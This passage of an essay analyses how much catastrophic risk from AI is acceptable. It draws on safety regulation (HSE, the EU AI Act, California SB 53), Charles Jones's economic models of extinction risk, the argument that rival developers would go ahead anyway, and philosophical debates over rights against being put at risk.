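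Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) promise to specify criteria for accepting systemic risk and use them to decide whether to go ahead with a model. They also recognise that they will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods, which resembles HSE's technology-based test. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that each company chooses the level of risk it considers acceptable. The company must define measurable tiers of risk in advance, based on what its models can do. This makes it harder to relax the criteria just before a release, but a company can still choose lenient criteria at the start.

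The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the law is aimed at these dangers rather than at bias, misinformation or loss of privacy. Under this definition, a model that seriously injured 51 people in one incident of the kind the law describes would have caused a catastrophe, but one that contributed to 10,000 deaths in separate incidents would not.

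HSE also pairs the number 50 with a maximum frequency, whereas California uses it to define how bad an event must be without limiting how likely it may be. An earlier draft of the bill, analysed by a California Assembly committee, used 100 people instead. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the bill does not prescribe any particular standard and requires developers only to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and a single injury can count as one if it results from a developer losing control of its model.

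The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing on changes that brought it much closer to California's law. Even the original version applied only to very large harms, but it would have made some levels of risk illegal, no matter how fully a company disclosed them.

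| Rule | Smallest harm it is designed for | Limit on one person's risk |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's individual ceilings | One death | 1 in 10,000 a year for the public; 1 in 1,000 for workers |
| HSE's criterion for large accidents | 50 deaths in one event | None |
| US nuclear safety goals | One death | 0.1% of comparable risks, for an average neighbour; not binding |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Harm to one person's health, safety or rights | No figure; the risk must be "acceptable" |
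| EU Code of Practice | Harm that can spread at scale | None; each company sets its own criteria |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | None |

### Proposals for a numerical limit on AI risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose risk thresholds, which would supply the probability that California leaves out. Their example is a rule that an AI system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. They think such thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably, so they would not yet base release decisions mainly on them. If estimates became more reliable, risk thresholds could inform those decisions more directly.

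HSE's limits could be applied to the earlier example of a new biological weapon that would kill 1 in 100 people. Each person's yearly risk of death in that example lay between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 20 million. HSE would place the higher risk in its tolerable region, so those responsible would have to keep reducing it until the burden of further measures was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. It would regard the lower risk as broadly acceptable. The estimate is too uncertain to show whether the stricter duty applies.

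The top estimate also implies roughly a 1 in 500 chance each year of the catastrophe, which would kill about 80 million people. That is ten times the frequency HSE tolerates for an accident that kills 50. A regulator that looked only at individual risk would miss this, so AI would need limits on both individual risk and the frequency of accidents that kill many people.

Deciding which sources of risk to count together is also hard. HSE applies its criterion for large accidents to a single industrial activity, such as all the plant that one company controls within a site boundary. The risk from AI has no such boundary, because an attacker may use models from several companies, along with ordinary laboratory equipment. A limit for each company could also fail to protect individuals. If ten companies each imposed a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year on the same person, each risk would be well below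 HSE's ceiling for the public, but the combined risk would reach it. A regulator would have to limit the total risk and divide that limit among the companies, including those that had not yet entered the market.

Older industries also had to regulate risk before they could measure it well, which weakens the objection that there is too little data to set limits for AI. HSE says that some of its own estimates are no more than "a complex set of expert judgements", with large margins of error. Such estimates are usually made pessimistic on purpose. Estimates of AI risk are worse, partly because they depend on what malicious people will try to do.

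HSE has also set limits where it could not calculate the chance of harm. Under its 2001 rules, it set maximum exposure limits for some dangerous substances with no known safe level. Each maximum was set at the level that was reasonably practicable in the workplaces where control was most difficult, and did not correspond to any particular probability of death. Capability thresholds similarly substitute for a limit on the risk itself. But employers had to comply with HSE's maximum and reduce exposure below it as far as was reasonably practicable. AI companies write their own capability thresholds and can revise them, as Anthropic did in 2026.

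### Whether rights can be weighed like safety risks

HSE's numerical limits all concern death. The AI Act also requires suppliers to judge whether the residual risk to fundamental rights is acceptable, and some lawyers, including Karen Yeung, object that rights cannot be traded off in this way. A carmaker may reasonably accept that a few brakes will fail, but an employer whose hiring software rejects one applicant in 10,000 because of her race cannot justify this by pointing out that the software saves everyone else time. The rejected applicant has her own complaint, which doesn't become weaker as more people benefit.

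In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, written before the Act became law, Fraser and Bello y Villarino called the Commission's draft unworkable because it required suppliers to reduce risks as far as possible, with no clear point at which to stop. They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness and a comparison of costs and benefits. But they didn't want suppliers to weigh these alone, so they also called for guidance from regulators and a say for affected people.

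Defenders of risk-based regulation can reply that the law already allows rights to be weighed against other aims. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a government may limit most rights if the limit has a basis in law, respects the essence of the right, and is a necessary and proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* draws on this tradition to interpret the Act, linking "acceptable residual risk" to proportionality, precaution and ALARP. Safety law also involves a fundamental right, the right to life, yet HSE tolerates some risk of death.

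The EU's new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent illustrates both ideas. According to the European Commission, it applies from 2 December 2026. Nobody may sell a system intended for this purpose, whatever benefits it might have, and consent must come from the person in the image. The ban restricts freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, but the EU argues that it is narrow and proportionate. However, a general-purpose image generator remains legal if its supplier takes "reasonable and adequate" measures against such images. These measures can be adequate if they "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of abuse, so a supplier can comply with the law even though some people may still become victims.

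The reply therefore refutes the claim that rights can never be balanced, but it doesn't show that a company may balance them as it would balance costs. A proportionality test includes checking whether a less harmful measure would achieve the same aim, and it protects the core of a right even when overriding it would bring large benefits. Some rights, such as the right not to be tortured, allow no balancing. Legislatures and courts also make the final decision on whether a limit is proportionate, whereas under Article 9 the supplier judges first, and it profits if the limit is found proportionate.

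## The case for weighing total benefits against total risks

The aggregate view holds that a risk is acceptable if its total expected benefits exceed its total expected harms, regardless of who receives them. Unlike European law, it sets no limit on how far a company may trade a fundamental right against its other aims. Utilitarian philosophers defend this view as a moral theory, and governments apply a version of it as cost-benefit analysis.

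The case for weighing total benefits against total risks starts from equality, although the view can sound callous. If every life counts the same, two deaths are worse than one, and a regulator who allows two deaths to prevent one has treated each of the two people as worth less than the person saved.

The aggregate view also counts the people who die because a technology arrives late. They are easy to overlook because nobody can name the patients an earlier drug would have saved. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years.

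Suppose that AI would halve the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%. Each year of delay would then expose everyone alive to an extra 1 in 200 chance of death, or about 40 million deaths in total. Even counting only people now alive, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than half a percentage point. The comparison is rough, because medicine mostly postpones the deaths of older people, whereas extinction would also kill the young.

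No one could follow a rule against imposing any risk on others. An ambulance endangers pedestrians, and a vaccine that prevents 10,000 deaths may cause one. Anyone who permits ambulances and vaccines accepts that benefits to some people can justify risks to others, and needs a way to decide when they do.

### Putting risks and benefits on one scale

To compare a risk of death with a benefit such as cheaper software, economists usually convert both into money. The value of a statistical life is the total that a large group would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency uses this measure to base the cost of endangering people on what they would pay to avoid similar risks. The usual American figure is about $10 million, while Britain's Health and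 Safety Executive (HSE) used £1 million in 2001.

Suppose a new AI service would save a million people $50 each but expose 10,000 others to a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. The benefit is $50 million and the expected harm is one death, valued at $10 million, so the service passes a cost-benefit test. Each exposed person would want about $1,000, a ten-thousandth of $10 million, to accept the risk. The users could fund this compensation by paying $10 each and would still be $40 better off.

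Economists call this the Kaldor–Hicks test, after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who proposed it in 1939. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. The test doesn't require actual compensation, so the 10,000 people may receive nothing.

Defenders of the test reply that governments make thousands of such decisions, and that someone who loses from one will probably gain from many others. This is a good defence of ordinary regulation. It is weaker if the same people keep losing, and it fails for a catastrophe that leaves nobody alive to benefit from later decisions.

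The value of a statistical life is also reliable only for small risks. Someone who would accept $1,000 to face a 1 in 10,000 chance of death would not accept $10 million for certain death. Because the figure depends on what people can pay, it is higher for the rich than for the poor. A government that wants every life to count equally has to use one figure for everyone, even though people would pay different amounts.

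### Growth against the risk of extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones used this kind of reasoning to ask how much extinction risk faster growth could justify. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023 working paper; published in a journal in 2024) begins with a deliberately simple model. In this model, advanced AI raises consumption per person by 10% a year, compared with the 2% at which the US economy has grown for the past 150 years, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones calls the 1% "completely made up", and he chose a very high growth rate to give AI the benefit of the doubt.

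After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(0.1T), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−0.01T). Society should choose the T that maximises this chance multiplied by people's utility, or wellbeing, which depends on their consumption c:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ū + log c if γ = 1.

The number γ (gamma) measures risk aversion. The higher it is, the faster extra consumption loses its value. Jones sets the utility of death at zero, and the constant ū makes being alive better than death.

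He chooses ū to fit the value of a statistical life. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, a value of $10 million works out to $250,000 per year of life, about six times the average American's yearly consumption of $40,000. A 1% chance of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, while another year of AI adds 10%, so society should continue using AI. But as people become richer, the value of a year of life rises relative to their consumption. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, because the 1% risk then offsets the 10% gain.

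How soon society should stop using the AI depends on γ. If γ is 1, the value of life rises so slowly that consumption should grow 55-fold before society stops. That takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the accumulated risk is 4%. If γ is 3, the accepted risk is about 2%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society shouldn't use the AI at all in any of these cases, because the risk would cost 12% of consumption, more than the 10% gained.

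In a second version of the model, society faces the whole risk at once, when it deploys the AI. The highest risk worth taking is

1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI if humanity survives).

For example, if success would make the future 25% better, society should accept a risk of up to 20%. Jones assumes that, without AI, consumption would grow by 2% a year and 1% of people would die each year. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking for several possible benefits.

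| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, lifespan doubled | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, lifespan doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption justifies little risk, because utility has a ceiling. On Jones's scale, an average American now has a utility of 6 a year and could never exceed 7, and ordinary growth would provide part of that gain without AI. When γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, and any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing, and much of the economic literature uses values above 1.

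Longer lives make far more difference than extra money because extra years don't lose their value as extra money does, so a lower death rate can be set directly against the risk of extinction. With γ at 2 and 10% growth, doubling the lifespan from 100 to 200 years raises the acceptable risk from about 5% to 29%. The economic case for accepting a large risk of extinction therefore depends mostly on medical advances, and on the assumption that only the dangerous AI could provide them. If a safer or slower system could find the same cures, the same calculation would favour that system.

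Jones acknowledges that his model leaves out the option of waiting until safety research has reduced the risk. An online post, *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, adds pauses to the model. Its author found an error in the original code in August 2025. In the corrected version, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger fell within the next two decades, this could justify spending 5% of GDP every year to reduce it, depending on how well the spending worked. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight.

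The aggregate view therefore requires more than that benefits exceed risks. A release that meets this condition could still be wrong if a further precaution would have increased the net benefit. HSE's duty to keep reducing tolerable risks follows similar reasoning.

### Objections to relying on totals

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls objected that utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons. Someone can sensibly accept a painful operation for a healthier old age, because the same person has both the pain and the benefit. But if one person suffers so that another can benefit, the benefit does not make up for the first person's loss. If a life is valued at $10 million, saving eleven million people a dollar each would outweigh one death, even though the person who died would have no share in the gain.

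Jones's model avoids this problem by assuming that everyone is alike. Everyone gains from growth and dies in a catastrophe, so whatever is best in total is also best for each person. But people differ, and Jones notes that the poor should be more willing than the rich to gamble for higher living standards. If γ is 2 and the yearly risk is 1%, then by his formula someone who consumes half the American average should want to use the AI for more than 11 years, accepting about an 11% chance of extinction. Someone who consumes twice the average should reject it from the start. The same decision has to apply to both, and the poorer person's gamble makes sense only if the growth reaches the poor.

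Defenders of weighing totals reply that they add up people's interests because each person matters. If one person's loss were enough to rule out any benefit to others, however large, the others would hardly count. The economist John Harsanyi argued that someone with an equal chance of being anyone in society would choose the rule with the highest average welfare. A regulator could give extra weight to harms that fall on the worst off, or compare totals only among harms of similar seriousness. These changes would answer much of Rawls's objection, but a regulator who adopts them concedes that it matters who bears the harm.

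Another objection is that companies profit from the risks they are weighing and have plenty of room to choose assumptions that suit them. Raising γ from 1 to 2 cuts the acceptable risk in Jones's first model from 33% to 4%, and no experiment can establish the right value for decisions about extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a few people with exceptionally low risk aversion may decide whether to deploy transformative AI. It also warns against assuming that we can infer how much extinction risk humanity should accept from a measure of how individuals spread their consumption over time.

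A defender can reply that this is a reason to change who does the weighing rather than to abandon it. A regulator could use the same method and publish its assumptions. The reply is right, but it gives little support to a company's own finding that its benefits exceed its risks, at least until someone independent has checked that finding.

The acceptable risk also depends on how much future people count. When Jones gives the future more weight, with γ at 2, infinite consumption and no change in lifespan, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. It would approach zero if the future counted in full, because extinction would destroy an endless future. But if AI also doubles the lifespan, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because later generations would live longer too.

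This result partly reflects Jones's assumption that the birth rate stays constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. He also gives a simpler example in which the same number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespan would double the population, and a utilitarian who didn't discount the future would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction to achieve it. People who care greatly about the distant future could be extremely cautious or extremely reckless, depending on what they expect from medicine.

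Jones's later result is a partial reply, because the case for spending at least 1% of GDP on safety doesn't depend on counting future generations. But any limit on the risk of extinction depends on how much they count. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. He notes that many people disagree, and that their view could justify lower limits on that risk.

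### The risk that one developer adds

Jones's model compares a world that uses advanced AI with one that doesn't. No single company faces that choice, because its rivals will probably continue if it stops. This is why companies appeal to marginal risk.

Since version 3.0, Anthropic's policy has set out when Anthropic may use this argument. If it judges industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on this argument to continue, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe any benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic promises to admit when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total.

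Rivals' behavior mattered less in earlier versions of Anthropic's policy. GovAI explains that the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. The current policy starts with weaker commitments than either, though Anthropic may strengthen them later.

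A clause in the framework that OpenAI has since begun to rewrite allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risk landscape has changed, and to announce the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the change doesn't "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause had drawn criticism. One weakness is that OpenAI's promised minimum also falls if the least careful company lowers its standards.

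Anthropic argues that a lone pause would let the least careful developers set the pace and leave careful ones unable to do safety research. It also says that this situation "has not yet arisen". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes the stronger claim that a company like Anthropic can make the total risk lower than if the company didn't exist. Other companies can adopt its safety techniques, and competition for staff encourages them to copy its practices. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He says that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in that practice. He also admits that being ahead "accelerates the field", which could cancel out some or all of the benefit.

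Recent events are a modest test of whether a company can slow down alone. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, says that no security incident forced the delay, and he calls six weeks very substantial because American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. He announced the delay less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

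These steps don't refute the argument about lone pauses, which is about delays long enough for less careful rivals to take the lead. But they suggest that competition limits how long a company can wait, rather than preventing it from waiting at all. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because he thinks it can be safe and highly beneficial. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely.

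### Whether "others would do it anyway" justifies the risk

Suppose five identical developers together create a 10.1% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. With any four of them, the chance would be 10%, and with none it would be zero. Each can truthfully say that it adds only 0.1 percentage points. But these contributions add up to 0.5 points, which leaves 9.6 points that no developer counts as its own. If they divided the whole risk equally, each would be responsible for about 2 points, or about twenty times the risk it adds.

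Even 0.1 percentage points is a lot, because it gives everyone on Earth a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, or eight million expected deaths. If the danger fell within a single year, each person's risk would be ten times HSE's ceiling for the public.

A developer that counts only the risk it adds should also count only the benefits it adds, not all the benefits of AI. If its rivals would find the same cures anyway, it can count only the benefit of making them arrive sooner or more safely.

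The argument from rivals can still justify going ahead in some cases. If the fifth developer's safety work reduced the total risk from 10% to 9.9%, everyone would be safer with that developer than without it. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, can take a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take it. A utilitarian would tell George to accept, but Williams thought this ignored George's integrity. In a 2014 paper on replaceability, William MacAskill argued that someone who takes a job in a harmful industry may do little extra harm if someone else would have done the same work.

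AI companies can rarely be as sure as George about what would happen without them. A company has no known successor, and its presence may speed up its rivals.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that it is a mistake to consider only the difference each person makes. Suppose two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither affects whether he dies, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. Parfit held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. On this view, the five developers together impose a 10.1% risk, and none of them can avoid responsibility by citing the other four.

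Another of Parfit's cases supports the argument better. Someone has tricked a man into drinking poison, and he will soon die in pain. A second person can save someone else's life, but only in a way that will kill the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thought the second person should do it. Nobody can undo the poisoning, whereas both people in the first case could have chosen not to shoot. The argument from rivals is therefore stronger for dangers that nobody can now remove, such as a dangerous model that people have already downloaded, than for models that rivals have yet to build.

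Amodei thinks some of the danger from future models is avoidable. He wants governments to help companies slow down together, and believes an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February, GovAI argued that, by its own reasoning, the company had to push harder for regulation. In November, Amodei proposed a law that would include outside testing and limits on the pace of development.

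If a company has tried to secure such an agreement and failed, pressure from its rivals may excuse it, much as a threat can excuse someone who does wrong. But an excuse reduces blame without making the act right, and it is less convincing from a company that chose to enter the race and profits from it. The people exposed still face the full 10.1%. A government able to restrain all five developers would have to judge whether the total risk was acceptable, and none of the five could strengthen its case by pointing out that it had added only 0.1 points.

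## Rights against being put at risk

In the example of the five developers, everyone on Earth faces a 10.1% chance of death. Even if no catastrophe happens, a utilitarian can still say that the developers took a terrible gamble. Someone who believes in individual rights may want to add that they wronged each person they put at risk, including those who never heard about it. That is true only if people have a right against being put at risk, as well as the more familiar right against being harmed.

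If burning down a woman's house violates her rights, how small must the chance of a fire be before an activity that might cause one violates no right? The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this problem in chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and found it hard to imagine a principled answer. The book tries to show that natural rights, which people hold independently of any government, allow for a minimal state. Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* that the attempt fails at every step. Even if Warren is right, the problem about risk remains for anyone who believes in rights.

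### Risks that come to nothing

Suppose a woman plays Russian roulette on her sleeping housemate. The chamber is empty, and the housemate never finds out. Judith Jarvis Thomson called a risk like this, which doesn't turn into harm, a "pure" risk. In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, Smith (2024) argues that the woman still violated her housemate's rights. No amount of pleasure could justify what she did, a bystander could have used force to stop her, and the state could punish her, all of which are typical of rights violations.

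A sceptic can agree that the shooter acted terribly but deny that she violated a right. In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy (1997) tentatively interprets Thomson's position in *The Realm of Rights* (1990) as being that a theory of rights doesn't have to explain risk. In "Imposing Risks", Thomson also took seriously, without endorsing, the view that whether an act was permissible depends partly on its actual consequences, which would mean that it could depend on luck.

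If people have a right only against harm, a developer that risks a catastrophe violates no right unless the catastrophe happens. But the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk was small. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 500, the developer would have a 98% chance of getting through ten years without one. A right only against harm is also little help to someone deciding whether to release a model, because nobody knows the outcome yet. Reeves (2015), in *Standard Threats*, argues that human rights largely protect people against the imposition of risk rather than against harm as such, partly because rights against risk can guide policy in advance.

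### The paralysis objection

The obvious proposal is that everyone has a right that others not impose risks of harm on them. McCarthy calls this the Risk Thesis and defends it. Its critics argue that it would paralyse us:

1. Everyone has a right that others not expose them to any risk of harm without their consent.
2. Driving, cooking and countless other ordinary activities expose other people to some risk of harm.
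3. Most of those people have not consented.
4. It is always wrong to do what another person has a right that you not do.
5. Therefore, driving and cooking are wrong.

Almost nobody accepts the conclusion, so at least one premise must be rejected. Ordinary activities certainly carry some risk. Making toast could start a fire that kills a neighbour, although Smith puts the chance on the order of one in billions. People can waive their rights by consenting, but a driver cannot ask every pedestrian for consent. The remaining options are to deny that the right covers every risk, however small or reasonable, or to deny that acting against a right is always wrong.

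### A threshold of probability

Perhaps people have a right only against high risks. Using the six-chambered revolver would then violate the housemate's rights, but making toast would not violate the neighbour's. HSE's ceilings on individual risk look like thresholds for such a right.

Any such line seems arbitrary, since a 1 in 10,000 chance of death hardly differs from a 1 in 11,000 chance. Nozick considered a rule that also takes severity into account, under which an action violates someone's rights if the expected harm to that person reaches a fixed value. The natural choice for this value is the smallest harm that would violate a person's rights if it were certain. But the natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights.

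If death is valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of death is equivalent to the certain loss of one cent. McCarthy imagines that driving past someone might impose a one-in-ten-million risk of death, which is a hundred times higher. The most principled threshold would therefore lead to paralysis again, because it would prohibit even driving past someone.

A defender of thresholds can point out that voting ages and speed limits are arbitrary too. Legislatures have to draw lines somewhere, and a line everyone knows about is useful even if another would have worked as well. This is a good defence of a legal limit, but it makes the right depend on whoever draws the line, which is worrying when AI companies write their own thresholds.

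Small risks also add up, as McCarthy shows with an example adapted from Dennis McKerlie. Smith wants to get rid of a toxic chemical cheaply. Dumping it in a pond would give one neighbour a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, while pouring it into a river would give each of a million people a one-in-a-million chance. If a risk violates a right only above a threshold between these two figures, only dumping it in the pond violates a right. Yet using the river would cause one expected death, 100,000 times as many as using the pond, and if the individual risks are independent, there is about a 63% chance that someone dies. On the same threshold, a technology that gave each of eight billion people a one-in-two-million chance of death would cause 4,000 expected deaths without violating anyone's rights.

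Risks can also accumulate on one person, as in the earlier example of ten companies that each stayed well below HSE's ceiling for the public but together reached it. Nozick noticed that fear can accumulate in a similar way, since many acts that are each too safe to frighten anyone can be frightening together. He thought banning them all would be too strict, but choosing which to allow seems to require a central authority, which a state of nature lacks.

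Nozick suggested in a footnote that a better line might depend on something other than probability, but he knew of no satisfactory theory that would supply one. The philosopher Martin Smith has since proposed such a line. If the shooter picks one of 100,000 six-chambered revolvers at random, and only one of them holds a bullet, the chance of death is 1 in 600,000. That could fall below a probability threshold, but playing still seems far worse than making toast. Smith explains the difference by arguing that a death would be a normal outcome of the game. The bullet had to be somewhere, so its being in that chamber would need no special explanation, whereas a fatal toast fire would need one, such as faulty wiring or a gas leak. He proposes a right against actions that could harm us without anything sufficiently abnormal happening.

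Applied to AI, Smith's proposed right might cover everyday errors but not the catastrophes that company frameworks concentrate on. If a company knows that its chatbot gets one drug dose in 10,000 wrong, a wrong dose needs no special explanation, so a user who relies on the answer is in a position like the housemate's. A pandemic that terrorists engineered with the chatbot's help would need a long explanation involving the terrorists, a working laboratory and failed safeguards. It is even less clear how the right would apply to a misaligned model, because developers don't understand their models well enough to say which outcomes would be normal.

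Smith also accepts the awkward result that polluting the river may violate nobody's rights if fences and trespassing laws normally keep people away from it. This could be so even if so many people live downstream that someone will probably get past the fence and come to harm.

### Rights that others may override

McCarthy keeps the right against being put at any risk, however small, but denies that acting against a right is always wrong. Suppose you need a drug to save your life, and the only supply belongs to someone who has plenty but is away on holiday. You may take what you need, but the drug still belongs to the owner, and you will owe compensation. Philosophers often say that you have infringed the owner's right without violating it, because a violation is an infringement without sufficient justification.

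On this view, imposing a risk is permissible if the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person exposed. McCarthy measures the burden by that person's expected harm, so a 10% chance of a ten-unit harm is the same burden as a certain harm of one unit. An ordinary drive imposes such a small burden that leisure can justify it. Speeding usually needs a better reason, such as getting a badly injured person to hospital. In normal circumstances, no benefit could justify exposing someone to very high levels of radiation without their consent.

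McCarthy took the main ideas behind this view from Thomson, but Thomson herself rejected the Risk Thesis. She thought a theory of rights should preferably avoid saying that a careful driver infringes the rights of everyone she passes. She also objected that infringing a right normally creates a duty to compensate, whereas drivers owe nothing to the people they pass safely. McCarthy suspects that trivial infringements seem odd only because we still half-believe that rights are absolute. He replies to the second objection that a guarantee of payment if harm occurs already compensates people for bearing the risk.

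Smith is not satisfied with this defence. If a desire for toast can justify infringing a right, rights seem to count for very little. Many philosophers think of rights as trumps that at least some reasons for acting can never outweigh, and a mild pleasure would be an obvious example.

McCarthy also needs to explain why a pleasant Sunday drive is permissible but Russian roulette that is just as safe and enjoyable is not. He suggests that the driver only foresees the risk, whereas the shooter intends it. Smith replies with an example in which a man's toaster is broken, and someone offers to make him toast if he first plays low-risk Russian roulette on his neighbour. The man wants only the toast, but playing would still be outrageous. Smith seems right about this case, and it suggests that McCarthy's sliding scale is missing some factor other than intention.

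Under the sliding scale, a developer infringes the rights of everyone it exposes to risk as soon as it releases a model, even if no one is later harmed. It therefore needs a justification at the time of release. McCarthy says that the good must be greater than the burden, and probably much greater, so an AI company that claims only that its benefits exceed its risks would not have shown enough.

But nobody has said how much greater the good must be. McCarthy provisionally accepts that the rights of many people can combine into a stronger constraint, which is how he explains why polluting the river is wrong. If their burdens simply add up, the test becomes

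total good ≥ k × total expected harm,

where k is some number above 1. This is cost-benefit analysis with a safety margin, like HSE's rule about "grossly disproportionate" costs. The right makes the test stricter without showing how strict it should be.

Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, argues that both thresholds and overridable rights face serious practical problems. Without an adequate account of the threshold, Holm thinks the paralysis objection seems fatal to a right against risk. This may be too harsh on McCarthy's view, under which everyone along the river at least counts and whoever imposes a risk must justify it.

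### Rights against unreasonable risk

A rights theorist could instead keep rights absolute but say they protect people only from unreasonable risk. This fits how people talk about driving, since a careful driver seems to infringe no right and a drunk driver clearly does. New York's legislature also used the phrase "unreasonable risk" in its original RAISE Act.

McCarthy considers a right against unreasonable risks and finds that it explains nothing if "unreasonable" just means "impermissible", since it would then say only that people may not impose impermissible risks. The right needs an independent account of which risks are reasonable. If a risk is reasonable whenever its total benefits exceed its total harms, the right does not protect individuals from being put at risk for the sake of a larger total benefit, as it was supposed to do. Hansson's idea of an equitable system of risk-taking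 would give the right more content, as would the contractualist idea of a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, but in either case the added idea, more than the right itself, would determine which risks are permissible.

The drug example raises another difficulty, because the owner still has a claim to compensation even though taking the drug was entirely reasonable. If rights against risk disappear whenever the risk is reasonable, they cannot explain why people sometimes owe something for risks they were justified in imposing. When a developer's model has caused no catastrophe, the theory implies only that the developer violated no right if the release was reasonable, and whether it was reasonable is usually what is in dispute.

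### Whether risk is itself a harm

If being at risk is bad for people even when nothing happens, the right against harm might already cover it. Finkelstein (2003) defends the view that risk is a harm in *Is Risk a Harm?*. Bowen (2022) reconstructs the argument in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*: people usually want not to be at risk, and frustrating that desire makes their lives go worse.

The legal philosopher Stephen Perry objects that people can prefer almost anything, so someone might prefer a risky situation to a safe one, and the risk would then not harm them. A defender might instead count only the desires people would have if they knew all the facts. But someone who knew all the facts would know whether the gun would fire, so there would be no risk left to object to. Bowen thinks the defender can escape this dilemma because people can know the odds without knowing the outcome.

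Bowen has a different objection to the desire-based view, on which being put at risk harms people because they want to avoid it. Suppose a man wants it to snow only so that he can go skiing. If it snows but he never goes, the snow does him no good. Most people likewise want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid harm, so if the harm never comes, they have lost nothing that they wanted for its own sake. Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, defends the desire-based view but calls it widely unpopular.

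On Finkelstein's view, a developer whose AI has never caused an accident may already have harmed many people by exposing them to a risk they didn't want to bear. Anyone who was glad to take the risk would not have been harmed. If Perry and Bowen are right, the developer has not harmed anyone just by exposing them to risk, although it may have caused fear or disruption.

That would not clear the developer of wrongdoing. A burglar who enters an empty house, takes nothing and leaves no trace violates the owner's rights without making her worse off. Bowen says elsewhere that people subjected to such a risk would feel wronged if they found out. He adds that these cases are especially hard for the leading theory of rights, which bases each right on its holder's wellbeing.

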